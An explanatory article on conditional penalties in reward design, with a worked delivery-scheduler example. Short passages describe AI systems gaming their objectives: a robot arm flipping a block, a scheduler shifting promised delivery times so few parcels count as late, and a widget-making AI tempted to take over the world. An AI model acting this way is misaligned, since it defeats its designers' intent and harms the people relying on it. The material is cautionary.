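# Conditional penalties in reward design: protecting secondary objectives while an optimiser pursues a primary one

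## What a conditional penalty is and why secondary objectives get sacrificed

A conditional penalty is a term in a reward or loss function that stays at zero while a secondary measure is good enough and grows as the measure gets worse than an agreed level. It is meant to stop an optimiser from improving on its main task by making something else worse. For instance, a heating controller that minimises energy use can be penalised for every degree by which a room leaves its comfort band, with no penalty or bonus for temperatures inside the band. Mathematicians have long used such terms to turn constrained problems into unconstrained ones. Designers of machine-learning systems use them to protect other things they care about from a program that is very good at raising one number.

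Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most *reward*. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, scoring that step. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) defines an *episode* as a complete sequence of interactions from a starting state to a final one. A day of deliveries or one drive across town could be an episode. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives every available action a probability in every situation. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode. Control engineers usually minimise a *cost* instead, which is a reward multiplied by −1, as *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains in its comparison of terms across fields. An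 *optimiser* is whatever does the searching, whether a learning algorithm or a planning program.

The *primary objective* is the quantity the designer mainly wants the optimiser to improve. A *secondary objective* is a quantity the designer does not want sacrificed for the primary one.

### One number, and what it leaves out

An optimiser picks the plan with the highest total score. If plan A scores 100.001 and plan B scores 100, it picks A, even when A wrecks something that neither total includes. It will not reject a gain as too small to be worth the damage unless the designer builds that rule into the total. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment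 in effect gives no weight to the rest, and the paper warns that this can lead to major disruption wherever disruption brings "even a tiny advantage" for the task. A designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could do damage in many other ways, and nobody can list them all. Conditional penalties have the same weakness, because they protect only the measures that somebody thought to include.

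Russell (2014) went further in *Of myths and moonshine*, arguing that when the objective depends on only some of the variables, the optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. The result then meets the stated objective without being what the designer wanted.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that how often an optimiser sacrifices secondary objectives depends on how unusual a result its primary objective calls for. In its example, an AI that makes widgets can produce 10 by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, 30 by innovative ones, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry and 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. An objective that rewards widgets without limit makes the last option attractive. A modest target, such as 15, lowers the pressure to sacrifice everything else but doesn't remove it. Suppose the reward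 is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. The expected reward is then minus the variance of v, minus the squared gap between the average of v and 15. An AI that already averages 15 widgets can therefore still gain by reducing the variance, for example by building excess capacity or taking control of its suppliers.

Some designers cap objectives. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes *satisficing* agents, which shift their emphasis away from an objective once its return reaches a suitable level. A conditional penalty caps the secondary objectives in this way and leaves the primary one uncapped.

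Leaving a quantity out of a reward function is the same as giving it a weight of zero. A nonzero weight that is too small does similar damage and is harder to spot, because the quantity does appear in the formula. Knox and colleagues looked for this problem in published reward functions for self-driving cars. For nine of them, they could calculate the total reward for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and for a car that never leaves its parking space. In seven of the nine, the drive that ended in a crash had the higher total, because the reward for half a trip's progress, relative to standing still, exceeded the collision penalty.

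The other two did better on that comparison but only slightly better on the next. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before each reward function scored driving lower than staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would score higher than staying parked. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road-safety standards do not apply.) If the collision penalty is raised, a learner whose early driving is poor may correctly find that it does best by never moving, and then stop improving. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had written a linear reward function and then adjusted its weights or attributes by trial and error until the learned behaviour looked satisfactory.

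### The general form, term by term

With a conditional penalty on each secondary measure, the total for an episode is

episode cost = primary cost + Σ multiplier × max(0, worsening beyond baseline − tolerance)

where the sum Σ runs over the secondary measures, each with its own baseline, tolerance and multiplier.

The *primary cost* is the main objective written as something to minimise. If the designer starts from a score to maximise, the primary cost is the negative of that score.

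The *baseline* is the level used to judge whether the secondary measure has got worse. It may be last month's average, the value at the start of the episode, a contractual standard, or whatever would have happened under some reference policy. The choice affects the agent's behaviour. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent penalised for every departure from the starting state would resist all change, including changes that other people make or that happen naturally. They suggest comparing with what would have happened if the agent had stayed passive, but note that passivity is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box.

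*Worsening* is how far a measure has moved from its baseline in the bad direction, which is up for a late-delivery rate and down for customer satisfaction. An improvement counts as negative worsening.

The *tolerance* is how much the designer lets a secondary objective worsen before the penalty starts. It allows for measurement noise, but a good optimiser will also let the secondary objective worsen within this limit if doing so improves the primary objective at all.

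The *max(0, …)* makes the penalty conditional. It returns the quantity inside when that is positive and zero otherwise, so there is no penalty anywhere within the limit. In *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, a penalty method multiplies a coefficient by any non-negative function that equals zero while the limit holds. The version above grows in proportion to the size of the violation and is called a *hinge penalty* because of the bend in its graph.

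The *multiplier* converts worsening into units of the primary objective. Suppose the baseline late-delivery rate is 4%, the tolerance is 0.5 percentage points and the multiplier is 7. A day with 5.2% late deliveries has worsened by 1.2 points, which exceeds the tolerance by 0.7, so the penalty is 7 × 0.7 = 4.9. Days at 4.4% and 2% incur no penalty.

A conditional penalty can fail to protect a secondary objective if its weight is too low. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers for heating and cooling in simulated buildings. One controller minimises energy and carbon cost plus a weight times the number of degrees by which each zone leaves its comfort band. The edges of the band serve as both baseline and tolerance, and the weight, in watts per degree, sets how much energy use counts as equal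 to a degree of discomfort. At a weight of 3,000, the controller cut energy and carbon cost by 3% compared with one that treated the band as a hard limit, but produced six times the comfort loss. At 1,000, it almost completely abandoned comfort.

*Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) includes a simulated cancer task with a penalty on changes in the number of natural killer cells, a type of immune cell. The baseline is the starting count and the tolerance is 1%. Unlike the general form, this penalty applies to increases as well as decreases, and once the deviation passes 1% it applies to the whole deviation and not just the excess, so the penalty jumps at the threshold. A maintenance planner in *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization* (2024) is closer to the one-sided form.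 Its plan must keep the probability of collapse below a safety threshold at low cost, and lowering the probability further brings no extra reward.

### A delivery scheduler

Imagine software that assigns parcels to vans. Its primary score measures efficiency relative to today's schedule, and the secondary measure is the late-delivery rate. Let x be the worsening of that rate in percentage points from today's level, so that a negative x means fewer late parcels than today. Allowing more lateness makes tighter routes possible, with diminishing returns, and the gain in primary score is

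G(x) = 6x − x²

The first percentage point of lateness adds 5 points to the score, the second adds 3 and the third adds 1. A fourth would subtract 1, so with no penalty the scheduler chooses x = 3 and gains 9 points. It goes from x = 2.9 to x = 3 even though this makes another 0.1% of all parcels late and adds only 0.01 points to the score.

The usual first remedy is a *weighted sum*, which subtracts the secondary measure multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 7, the scheduler maximises 6x − x² − 7x, or −x − x², which peaks at x = −0.5. Lateness no longer rises, but the scheduler overshoots, giving up 3.25 points of primary score to earn a bonus of 3.5 for punctuality that nobody had asked it to improve. The conditional penalty, with the same multiplier of 7 and no tolerance, subtracts 7 × max(0, x). Above zero, each increase in x adds more to the penalty than to the primary score. Below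 zero, there is no bonus to offset the lost efficiency, so the scheduler stops at x = 0.

| What the scheduler maximises | Chosen x | Primary score | Penalty or bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(x) | 3 | 9 | none | 9 |
| G(x) − 7x | −0.5 | −3.25 | +3.5 | 0.25 |
| G(x) − 7 × max(0, x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether x = −0.5 is a mistake depends on why 7 was chosen. If the company would really trade 7 points of efficiency for each percentage point of punctuality, in either direction, then x = −0.5 is the right answer and the conditional penalty misses a small gain. If somebody chose 7 only to discourage losses of punctuality, then x = −0.5 is a mistake, because it results from the weighted sum also rewarding gains in punctuality.

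The designer also needs to know less to set a conditional penalty than to set a weighted sum. In this example the weighted sum leads to x = (6 − weight)/2, which is zero only if the weight is exactly 6. The conditional penalty gives x = 0 for every multiplier of 6 or more, an instance of the exact penalty theorem. If the penalty has a tolerance of half a percentage point, the scheduler uses all of it and gains 2.75, leaving no safety margin. The penalty also gives the scheduler no reason to improve punctuality, even where doing so wouldn't reduce the primary objective.

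Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same distinction in their case against fixed weighted sums in deep learning. A weighted sum penalises the measure itself, while a classical penalty method, which they exempt from their criticism, penalises only violations of a limit on it. They object that a weight fixes the rate at which one objective is traded for another but does not control the resulting level. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, and tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between roughly 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. The weight that came closest to the target gave a classifier with 74% accuracy, against 84% for a method that adjusted the weight during training and brought the average to 70%. They concede that a finer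 search might have found a weight that worked.

For some problems, no weight works. Ramirez and colleagues use a small example: choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit. The weighted sum cos x + c sin x curves downwards over the whole range, so its lowest point is always at one end. Any weight c below 1 puts the minimum at π/2, where sin x is 1 whatever the limit, and any weight above 1 puts it at 0, where sin x is zero, far lower than the limit requires. A conditional penalty applies only to the amount by which sin x exceeds the limit. With a limit of 0.5 and a multiplier of 2, the total is 1 at x = 0, about 0.87 where sin x equals 0.5, and 1 again at π/2, so the minimum falls exactly on the limit.

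That advantage holds for requirements, which have a level that counts as good enough. Ramirez and colleagues accept that an ordinary penalty or a multi-objective method may fit better when the designer always wants more of a quantity.

### Proxies, gaming and the available evidence

The late-delivery rate is a *proxy* for punctuality, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. A conditional penalty acts only on the proxy.

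Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it hard. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, observing that statistical regularities tend to collapse once authorities use them for control.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

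Either problem can leave a conditional penalty at zero while the objective it should protect gets worse. If the scheduler can also set the delivery times that customers see, it can make each one a day later, and hardly any parcels will count as late.

Evidence on how well conditional penalties work comes from mathematics, experiments and practice. Mathematical results show what a perfect optimiser would do with a given formula, usually assuming that the measures are accurate. Experiments with simulated agents and language models test learners that are far from perfect, in settings where researchers can directly record losses on the secondary objectives. Records from companies and regulators cover cases where the stakes are real and people have reasons to game a limit, but seldom include a comparison case without the penalty.

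## How the shape and size of a penalty decide which trade-offs are accepted

A perfect optimiser worsens a secondary measure whenever doing so raises the primary score by more than the penalty. The outcome therefore depends on how fast the primary score and the penalty each rise as the measure worsens. In the delivery scheduler's case, the primary score rises by 6x − x² points for x percentage points of extra lateness.

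### The shadow price

The *shadow price* of a limit is the rate at which the best achievable primary result rises as the limit loosens slightly. If the company allowed 0.1 percentage points of extra lateness, the scheduler could gain 0.59 points of efficiency, or 5.9 per percentage point of lateness. Allowing 0.01 percentage points would add 0.0599, or 5.99 per percentage point. The ratio approaches 6 as the step shrinks, so the shadow price at x = 0 is 6. Because returns diminish, the shadow price falls as the limit loosens. It is 5 at x = 0.5, 4 at x = 1 and zero at x = 3, where the scheduler would stop even without a limit.

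Mathematicians call this number a dual variable or a Lagrange multiplier, which is easy to confuse with the multiplier in a penalty. Both are measured here in points of efficiency per percentage point of lateness, but the designer chooses the penalty multiplier, whereas the shadow price depends on the vans, roads and parcels, so it can change even when the reward function doesn't. If a holiday rush doubles every gain from lateness, the shadow price at x = 0 rises to 12, and a multiplier of 7, which used to keep x at zero, now allows x to reach 1.25.

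### The exact penalty theorem

A hinge penalty whose multiplier exceeds the shadow price has the same solutions as a hard limit if returns diminish. I. I. Eremin and Willard Zangwill introduced such penalties in the 1960s. Burke describes them in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (1991) as a natural extension of the older "big-M" method, which puts a very large penalty on a quantity to force it to zero.

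The proof takes a few lines. For any plan the optimiser might choose, let f be its primary score and v the amount by which it exceeds the limit, with v = 0 for a plan within the limit. Let f* be the best score of any plan within the limit, and λ the shadow price. Diminishing returns guarantee that no plan gains more than λ per unit of violation:

f ≤ f* + λv

Now subtract a hinge penalty with a multiplier m greater than λ. A plan that breaks the limit has a positive v, so its total satisfies

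f − mv < f − λv ≤ f*

A plan within the limit incurs no penalty, so its total is f, which is at most f*. The best total is therefore f*, and only the best plans within the limit reach it. With several limits, each multiplier has to exceed the shadow price of its own limit. A single shared multiplier has to exceed the largest shadow price.

If m equals λ, the "less than" in the proof becomes "at most". The best permitted plan is still optimal, but a plan that breaks the limit may tie with it. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* gives the example of minimising x while keeping x at 1 or more. The shadow price is 1, and with a hinge penalty the total for any x below 1 is (1 − m)x + m. If m is above 1, the minimum is at x = 1, the correct solution. If m is below 1, the total falls without bound as x decreases. If m is exactly 1, the total is 1 for every x at or below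 the limit, so x = −1,000 ties with x = 1.

Published versions of the theorem differ on whether the multiplier must exceed the largest shadow price or may equal it. The textbook chapter requires a strict inequality. In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) apply hinge penalties to the constrained Markov decision process, a decision problem in which an agent maximises reward while keeping expected costs below fixed limits. They state that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions when the multiplier is *at least* as large as the largest shadow price. Their proof shows that the best permitted policy remains optimal at equality, but it does not rule out that a policy that breaks a limit is also optimal. Their inequalities show only that such a policy does no better than the permitted one, which they treat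 as a contradiction. The two policies could tie, so the condition should be "more than" rather than "at least".

Yang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the strict version. They penalise estimates of long-run reward for breaking a set of consistency conditions, and prove that the right estimates are the only solution once the multipliers exceed the corresponding shadow prices. The proof covers the tabular case, which stores a separate value for each combination of situation and action, but not the neural networks that they train. A multiplier is unlikely to equal its shadow price by accident, but a designer who can calculate the shadow price should set the multiplier above it by some margin.

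### Choosing a multiplier without knowing the shadow price

Designers seldom know the shadow price in advance. Rajoriya, Pradhan and Rajawat (2025), in *Hinge-Proximal Stochastic Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization with Functional Constraints*, bound it using one plan that is comfortably inside the limit. If that plan has slack s and scores B less than the best permitted plan, the shadow price is at most B/s. The bound relies on diminishing returns, which ensure that going past the limit raises the score by no more per unit than using up the slack did.

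In the scheduler's case, a schedule that cuts lateness by one percentage point scores 7 points less than today's, so the shadow price is at most 7. A schedule with half a point of slack scores 3.25 less, which tightens the bound to 6.5. A designer who doesn't know the best permitted score can use an overestimate of it. Suppose the designer knows only that no schedule could gain more than 9 points and that the schedule with one point of slack loses 7. The designer adds these to get a bound of 16. Any multiplier above 16 is certain to work, though it is far larger than necessary.

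Another bound holds whether or not returns diminish. If an optimiser could have kept to the limit at no loss, it breaks the limit only when the primary gain at least equals the penalty, so the violation can't exceed the gain divided by the multiplier. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound of this form for fine-tuning, in which a language model is trained further on example answers. If the scheduler can gain at most 9 points in total, a multiplier of 7 caps the worsening at about 1.3 percentage points and a multiplier of 90 caps it at 0.1, however high the shadow price is.

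Multipliers of 7 and 7,000 work equally well for a perfect optimiser, since both give x = 0, but an unnecessarily large multiplier harms a real learner. Zhang and colleagues cannot compute one of the expectations they need, so they substitute one estimated from the previous policy's behaviour, and the worst-case error from this substitution grows in proportion to the multiplier. According to the textbook chapter, a penalised function with an excessive multiplier is also hard to minimise and may need many more steps. A sensible multiplier is therefore the shadow price plus a margin to cover the days when that price rises.

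### Quadratic penalties and fixed fines

A *quadratic penalty* grows with the square of the violation. With a penalty of μx² on positive x, the scheduler maximises 6x − x² − μx², which peaks at

x = 3/(1 + μ)

A μ of 2 gives x = 1, a μ of 29 gives 0.1 and a μ of 299 gives 0.01, but no finite μ brings x to zero. The slope of the penalty is 2μx, which is zero at the limit, so the first small amount of lateness is barely penalised. With μ = 7, a worsening of 0.01 points incurs a penalty of 0.0007 and brings a gain of 0.0599, over 80 times as much. A worsening of 3 points would incur a penalty of 63 and bring a gain of only 9.

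Every smooth penalty has this defect, as a short proof in the textbook chapter shows. A penalty that is zero at the limit and never negative has its lowest value there, so if it is smooth, its slope at that point must be zero. The slope of the total at the limit is then just the slope of the primary score. Unless that is also zero, the optimiser gains by stepping over the limit. An exact penalty of this kind therefore needs a kink, which the hinge has. The chapter also shows that a quadratic penalty with a large multiplier leaves a violation roughly proportional to the shadow price divided by the multiplier, which is about 3/μ for the scheduler.

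Smooth penalties are still useful for proving that training converges. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, used a quadratic penalty to keep an exploring agent within safety limits, and their convergence proof depends on the penalised objective being smooth. To guarantee a violation below ε, they set the multiplier in proportion to 1/ε, so guaranteeing a tenfold smaller violation requires a tenfold larger multiplier. A larger multiplier slows learning. In their grid world, training took 2,200 rounds to converge with a multiplier of 0.005 and 10,000 with a multiplier of 100.

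Control engineers often combine linear and quadratic penalties. In model predictive control, a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the start of each plan. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* explains that designers usually make the penalty exact by including a linear term, that exactness may be lost if this term is too small, and that a large one can do harm. Adding a quadratic term helps limit the violation when the linear term is too small. For example, a hinge with a multiplier of 5 lets the scheduler worsen lateness by 0.5 points, and adding 2x² cuts this to about 0.17.

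A *fixed fine* subtracts the same amount for any worsening, regardless of size. With a fine of 8, the scheduler chooses x = 3, gains 9 and loses 8, for a net gain of 1 point. Once it has incurred the fine, further harm adds no penalty, so it goes as far as it would with no penalty at all. The fine prevents small losses, because no worsening below 2 points gains enough to offset it, but it fails to prevent large ones, where the quadratic penalty is strong.

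Only a fine above 9, the largest gain available, makes x = 0 the best choice. Even then, a program that searches in small steps may not find it. If the fine is 10 and the search starts at x = 1, where the total is −5, each small increase in x raises the total until it reaches −1 at x = 3. The search stops there, although x = 0 would give a total of 0. A hinge with a multiplier of 7 avoids this problem. At x = 1 the total falls at a rate of 3 per point of lateness, so small steps lead back to the limit.

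Some penalties combine a fine with a hinge. The one in the cancer simulation jumps at the tolerance because it counts the whole deviation, not only the excess. Under a penalty of this kind with a tolerance of 0.5 and a multiplier of 4, the scheduler stops at x = 0.5, because any further lateness would immediately add 2 points to the penalty. Under an ordinary hinge with the same tolerance and multiplier, it continues to x = 1.

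### Barriers and strict priority

A *logarithmic barrier* is a cost that rises to infinity as a plan approaches the limit from inside. For the scheduler it could be −t × log(−x), where t sets the strength and x must be negative. With t = 1 the best choice is x = −0.16, and with t = 0.1 it is about −0.017. The scheduler always keeps some distance from the limit, roughly t divided by the shadow price, and loses some efficiency as a result. A barrier is not strictly a conditional penalty, because it also applies inside the limit, where it rewards punctuality beyond what the limit requires, though at a diminishing rate.

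A barrier also needs a starting point inside the limit. Today's schedule, at x = 0, lies exactly on the limit, where the barrier is infinite, so the program would have to begin with a more punctual schedule or the company would have to allow some tolerance. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer the hinge in reinforcement learning, where an untrained policy may well break the limits and a barrier method then needs a separate recovery stage before it can start. They add that the barrier can cause numerical problems as it approaches infinity, and that its solution does not exactly match that of the constrained problem.

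*Strict priority* uses no exchange rate between objectives. The optimiser compares plans on the secondary objective first and uses the primary one only to choose between plans that tie. The result depends on what counts as a tie. If the comparison uses the amount of violation, all plans within the limit tie and the scheduler picks x = 0. If it uses the late-delivery rate itself, the scheduler cuts lateness as far as it can, however much efficiency is lost. Gating, which rewards one objective only when another has been satisfied, applies a similar ordering to the rewards of language models.

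Under strict priority, a plan that exceeds the limit by 0.001 points loses to today's schedule even if it would gain 1,000 points of efficiency. This may be right for a limit on deaths, but it looks excessive for late parcels, particularly on days when nobody can meet the limit. Suppose snow closes a main road, and removing the last avoidable 0.01 percentage points of lateness would reduce efficiency by 5 points, a rate of 500 points per percentage point. Strict priority would still require removing it, whereas a hinge with a multiplier of 7 would accept the lateness. Unlike strict priority, a finite multiplier therefore also limits how much efficiency the designer will give up for each point of improvement in the secondary objective.

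### Why small trade-offs survive

To stop small trade-offs, a penalty has to exceed the *marginal gain*, which is what the next small bit of worsening would add, starting from the first bit. The multiplier does not have to exceed the total gain. A multiplier of 7 stops every loss even though the scheduler could gain 9 points in total, because the first bit of lateness gains only 6 points per percentage point. A heavy penalty on large losses does not by itself prevent small ones. With a penalty of 7x², a worsening that gains 9 points would incur a penalty of 63, but the scheduler still settles at x = 0.375.

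Small losses get through for different reasons, and a larger multiplier does not prevent all of them. A tolerance of 0.5 lets through a loss of 0.5 points whether the multiplier is 7 or 7,000, so the designer has to reduce the tolerance. With no tolerance and a multiplier of 4, the scheduler stops at x = 1, where the marginal gain has fallen to 4. Raising the multiplier reduces this loss, and any value above 6 eliminates it. Under a quadratic penalty, raising the multiplier shrinks the loss but never eliminates it, so the designer has to change the penalty's shape or accept the remaining loss.

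The multiplier needed to enforce a limit also depends on the tolerance. With no tolerance, the limit is x = 0, where the shadow price is 6, so a multiplier of 5.5 is too low and the scheduler exceeds the limit by 0.25 points. With a tolerance of 0.5, the shadow price at the limit is only 5, so the same multiplier stops the scheduler exactly at the limit.

Wang and colleagues separate the two settings in a hinge penalty for fine-tuning, which protects a language model's existing preferences between possible next words. One setting is how much of its original strength a preference must keep to avoid the penalty, and the other is the penalty per unit of shortfall. They describe the two as "not interchangeable" and point out that a finite penalty rate can leave some shortfalls in place.

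### Straight-line gains, increasing returns and infinite slopes

A multiplier slightly below the shadow price lets through only a small loss if returns diminish quickly. Suppose instead that the gain rises linearly, as 6x, until x = 5 and then stays constant. Under a hinge with a multiplier of 5, each percentage point of lateness up to x = 5 adds 6 to the gain and 5 to the penalty, so the scheduler chooses x = 5. With a multiplier of 7, each point adds more penalty than gain, so the scheduler stays at zero. At exactly 6, every value from 0 to 5 ties. A small error in a multiplier near 6 can therefore determine whether the hinge permits the whole loss or none of it.

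A quadratic penalty fails less abruptly. With 2x², the scheduler stops at x = 1.5, where the marginal penalty equals the constant marginal gain. Adding the hinge that was too weak on its own, for a total penalty of 5x + 2x², reduces the loss to 0.25. The table gives the scheduler's choice of x under each penalty, for the original curved gain and for the straight one.

| Penalty on worsening | Curved gain, 6x − x² | Straight gain, 6x up to x = 5 |
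|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 |
| Hinge, multiplier 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Hinge, multiplier 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Hinge, multiplier 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge, multiplier 7, tolerance 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Quadratic, 2x² | 1 | 1.5 |
| Quadratic, 7x² | 0.375 | 0.43 |
| Hinge plus quadratic, 5x + 2x² | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Fixed fine of 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Logarithmic barrier, t = 1 | −0.16 | −0.17 |
| Strict priority for the limit | 0 | 0 |

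Straight-line gains also occur in practice. In the method of Yang and colleagues, lowering all the reward estimates together improves the main objective at a constant rate of 0.15 per unit. When they switched off part of the penalty, the remaining penalty rose by only 0.013 per unit, and the lowest estimates fell to around minus one million in a task where the true values must lie between −200 and 200. The heating controller that almost completely abandoned comfort at a weight of 1,000 watts per degree may be a milder case. Heat loss is roughly proportional to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, so each further degree of discomfort probably saves about as much energy as the last.

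Increasing returns are worse, because a multiplier above the shadow price may then fail. Suppose the gain is x + x² up to x = 5, perhaps because enough lateness would let the company close a depot. The shadow price at x = 0 is only 1. A hinge with a multiplier of 2 makes any worsening of less than 1 point unprofitable, so a program that searches in small steps from the current schedule stays there. A program that searches more widely finds x = 5, where the gain is 30 and the penalty is only 10. The company would therefore keep its punctuality with a weak optimiser but lose it after switching to a better one.

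The multiplier must exceed the highest *average* gain per unit of worsening, across all achievable amounts of worsening. In the depot example, this is 30/5, or 6. When returns diminish, the first bit of worsening is the most profitable, so the highest average equals the shadow price and the simple rule is correct. For the general case, the theorem in the textbook chapter guarantees only a local solution, one that is better than nearby plans. The proof by Zhang and colleagues assumes that no policy, near or far, gains more than the shadow price per unit of violation, which may not hold when returns increase.

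For some penalty shapes, no multiplier is large enough. The textbook chapter gives the example of minimising −5x² + y² while holding x at 1. The penalty is half the multiplier times the squared violation, and for any multiplier below 10 the total has no minimum, because the gain from moving x away from 1 eventually grows faster than the penalty. A penalty proportional to the violation fails at every multiplier, since 5x² eventually exceeds any linear penalty. Real measures usually have natural bounds, which rule out infinite gains, but the multiplier needed may still be far larger than one would estimate from the shadow price.

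The hinge can also fail at the limit if the gain is infinitely steep there. With a gain of 6√x, loosening the limit by 0.0001 brings 0.06, or 600 per unit, and loosening it by 0.000001 brings 6,000 per unit. Under a hinge with multiplier m, the scheduler exceeds the limit by 9/m², which is 0.18 when m is 7 and 0.0025 when m is 60, but never zero. Burke proves that a finite exact penalty exists for a solution exactly when the problem is *calm* there, meaning that loosening the limit by a small amount improves the result nearby by no more than some fixed multiple of that amount. Mathematicians are still working out the conditions for harder cases. *Exact penalty functions in optimization with unbounded constraint sets* (2025) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for problems where the set of permitted plans may be unbounded, which few earlier studies had covered.

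Calmness is a weak requirement, and a designer can often restore it by moving the limit. Burke cites results showing that, under mild conditions, the problem is calm at some limit arbitrarily close to the original one. With the gain of 6√x, raising the lateness limit by 0.01 percentage points lowers the shadow price from infinity to 30. Any multiplier above 30 then holds the scheduler exactly at the new limit.

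## Where the condition is checked: each step, each episode or the average

A designer can apply the formula max(0, worsening − tolerance) at every step, once per episode, or once to the average over many episodes. The same policy can incur very different penalties depending on this choice.

Suppose weather and traffic push the late-delivery rate 2 percentage points above or below its planned level with equal chance, whatever the scheduler does. If the plan keeps lateness at today's level, the mean has not worsened, so a hinge penalty on the average is zero. A hinge with a multiplier of 7 on each day's rate gives a penalty of 14 on bad days and zero on good ones, or 7 on average.

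### The noise effect

For any worsening X that varies from episode to episode,

average of max(0, X) ≥ max(0, average of X)

The reason is that max(0, X) is never less than zero or X, so its average can't be less than zero or the average of X. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for every convex function. The two sides are equal only if X never changes sign. Otherwise, good episodes cancel bad ones on the right-hand side but not on the left.

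Noise also weakens the hinge. If the scheduler plans for x points of extra lateness, the outcome is x + 2 on half the days and x − 2 on the rest. For x between −2 and 2, only the bad days incur a penalty, so the average penalty is 3.5 × (x + 2). It rises by 3.5 per point instead of 7, with no kink at zero. The scheduler's gain is still 6x − x², so it settles at x = 1.25, whereas the same multiplier held it at zero without noise. A multiplier of 12 brings it back to zero, and 14 pushes it to −0.5. Over this range, the per-episode hinge behaves like a weighted sum with half the weight and needs the same precise tuning. A tolerance of 2 points restores the kink at zero, and any multiplier of 12 or more then holds the scheduler there.

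The per-episode hinge also rewards predictability. At x = 0 with no tolerance, the scheduler would give up to 3.5 points of efficiency to shrink the daily swing by one percentage point. This trade is sensible if customers suffer on the bad days, but it wastes efficiency if the swings are only counting errors.

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, found a similar effect in a simulated four-legged robot. One of their comparison methods penalised power use with a fixed weight and gave no extra reward for speed above a target, which amounts to a per-step hinge on slowness. With a target of 0.5 metres per second, the robot stood still under the heaviest weight and overshot by 0.13 to 0.26 metres per second under the three lighter ones. Bohez and colleagues explain that a larger margin makes the speed less likely to drop briefly below the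 target.

Applying the hinge to an average removes this effect only if the designer knows the true average, but a learner has to estimate it from a batch of episodes. In the delivery example, the expected penalty at x = 0 is 7 for a batch of one day, 3.5 for two days and still about 0.56 for a hundred. Wolf and colleagues describe a related bias in the training signal, which depends on noisy estimates of both the violation and the direction that would reduce it.

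### What a limit on the average lets through

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning limits averages, because it starts from the constrained Markov decision process. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of limit and describe this one as among the most popular. Its ingredients are:

- a set of states s and a set of actions a
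- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
- a distribution of starting states and an episode length H
- a reward r(s, a)
- for each secondary objective i, a cost cᵢ(s, a) of zero or more and a limit dᵢ

The problem is to find the policy π that solves

maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every i

Σ sums over the steps of an episode, and E averages over the episodes π could produce. Some versions also discount later steps. The definition compares only the resulting average with dᵢ, so it limits expected totals but not any single step or episode.

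Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy whose cost is zero in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit.

Because these costs cannot be negative, the limit does restrict how common bad episodes are. If the limit is d, at most a fraction d/k of episodes can have a cost of k or more, so with a limit of 25, no more than a quarter can have a cost of 100 or more. Wachi and colleagues similarly use the fact that the chance of entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. Limiting that number to 0.001 per episode means that at most one episode in a thousand can include an unsafe step.

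This protection disappears if good results count as negative costs. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a language model's unsafe answers have costs above zero and its safe answers have costs of zero or below. Answers with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. The paper calls this "safety compensation". One of the paper's starting models already met the average limit while nearly half its answers were unsafe, and further training against that limit didn't make it safer.

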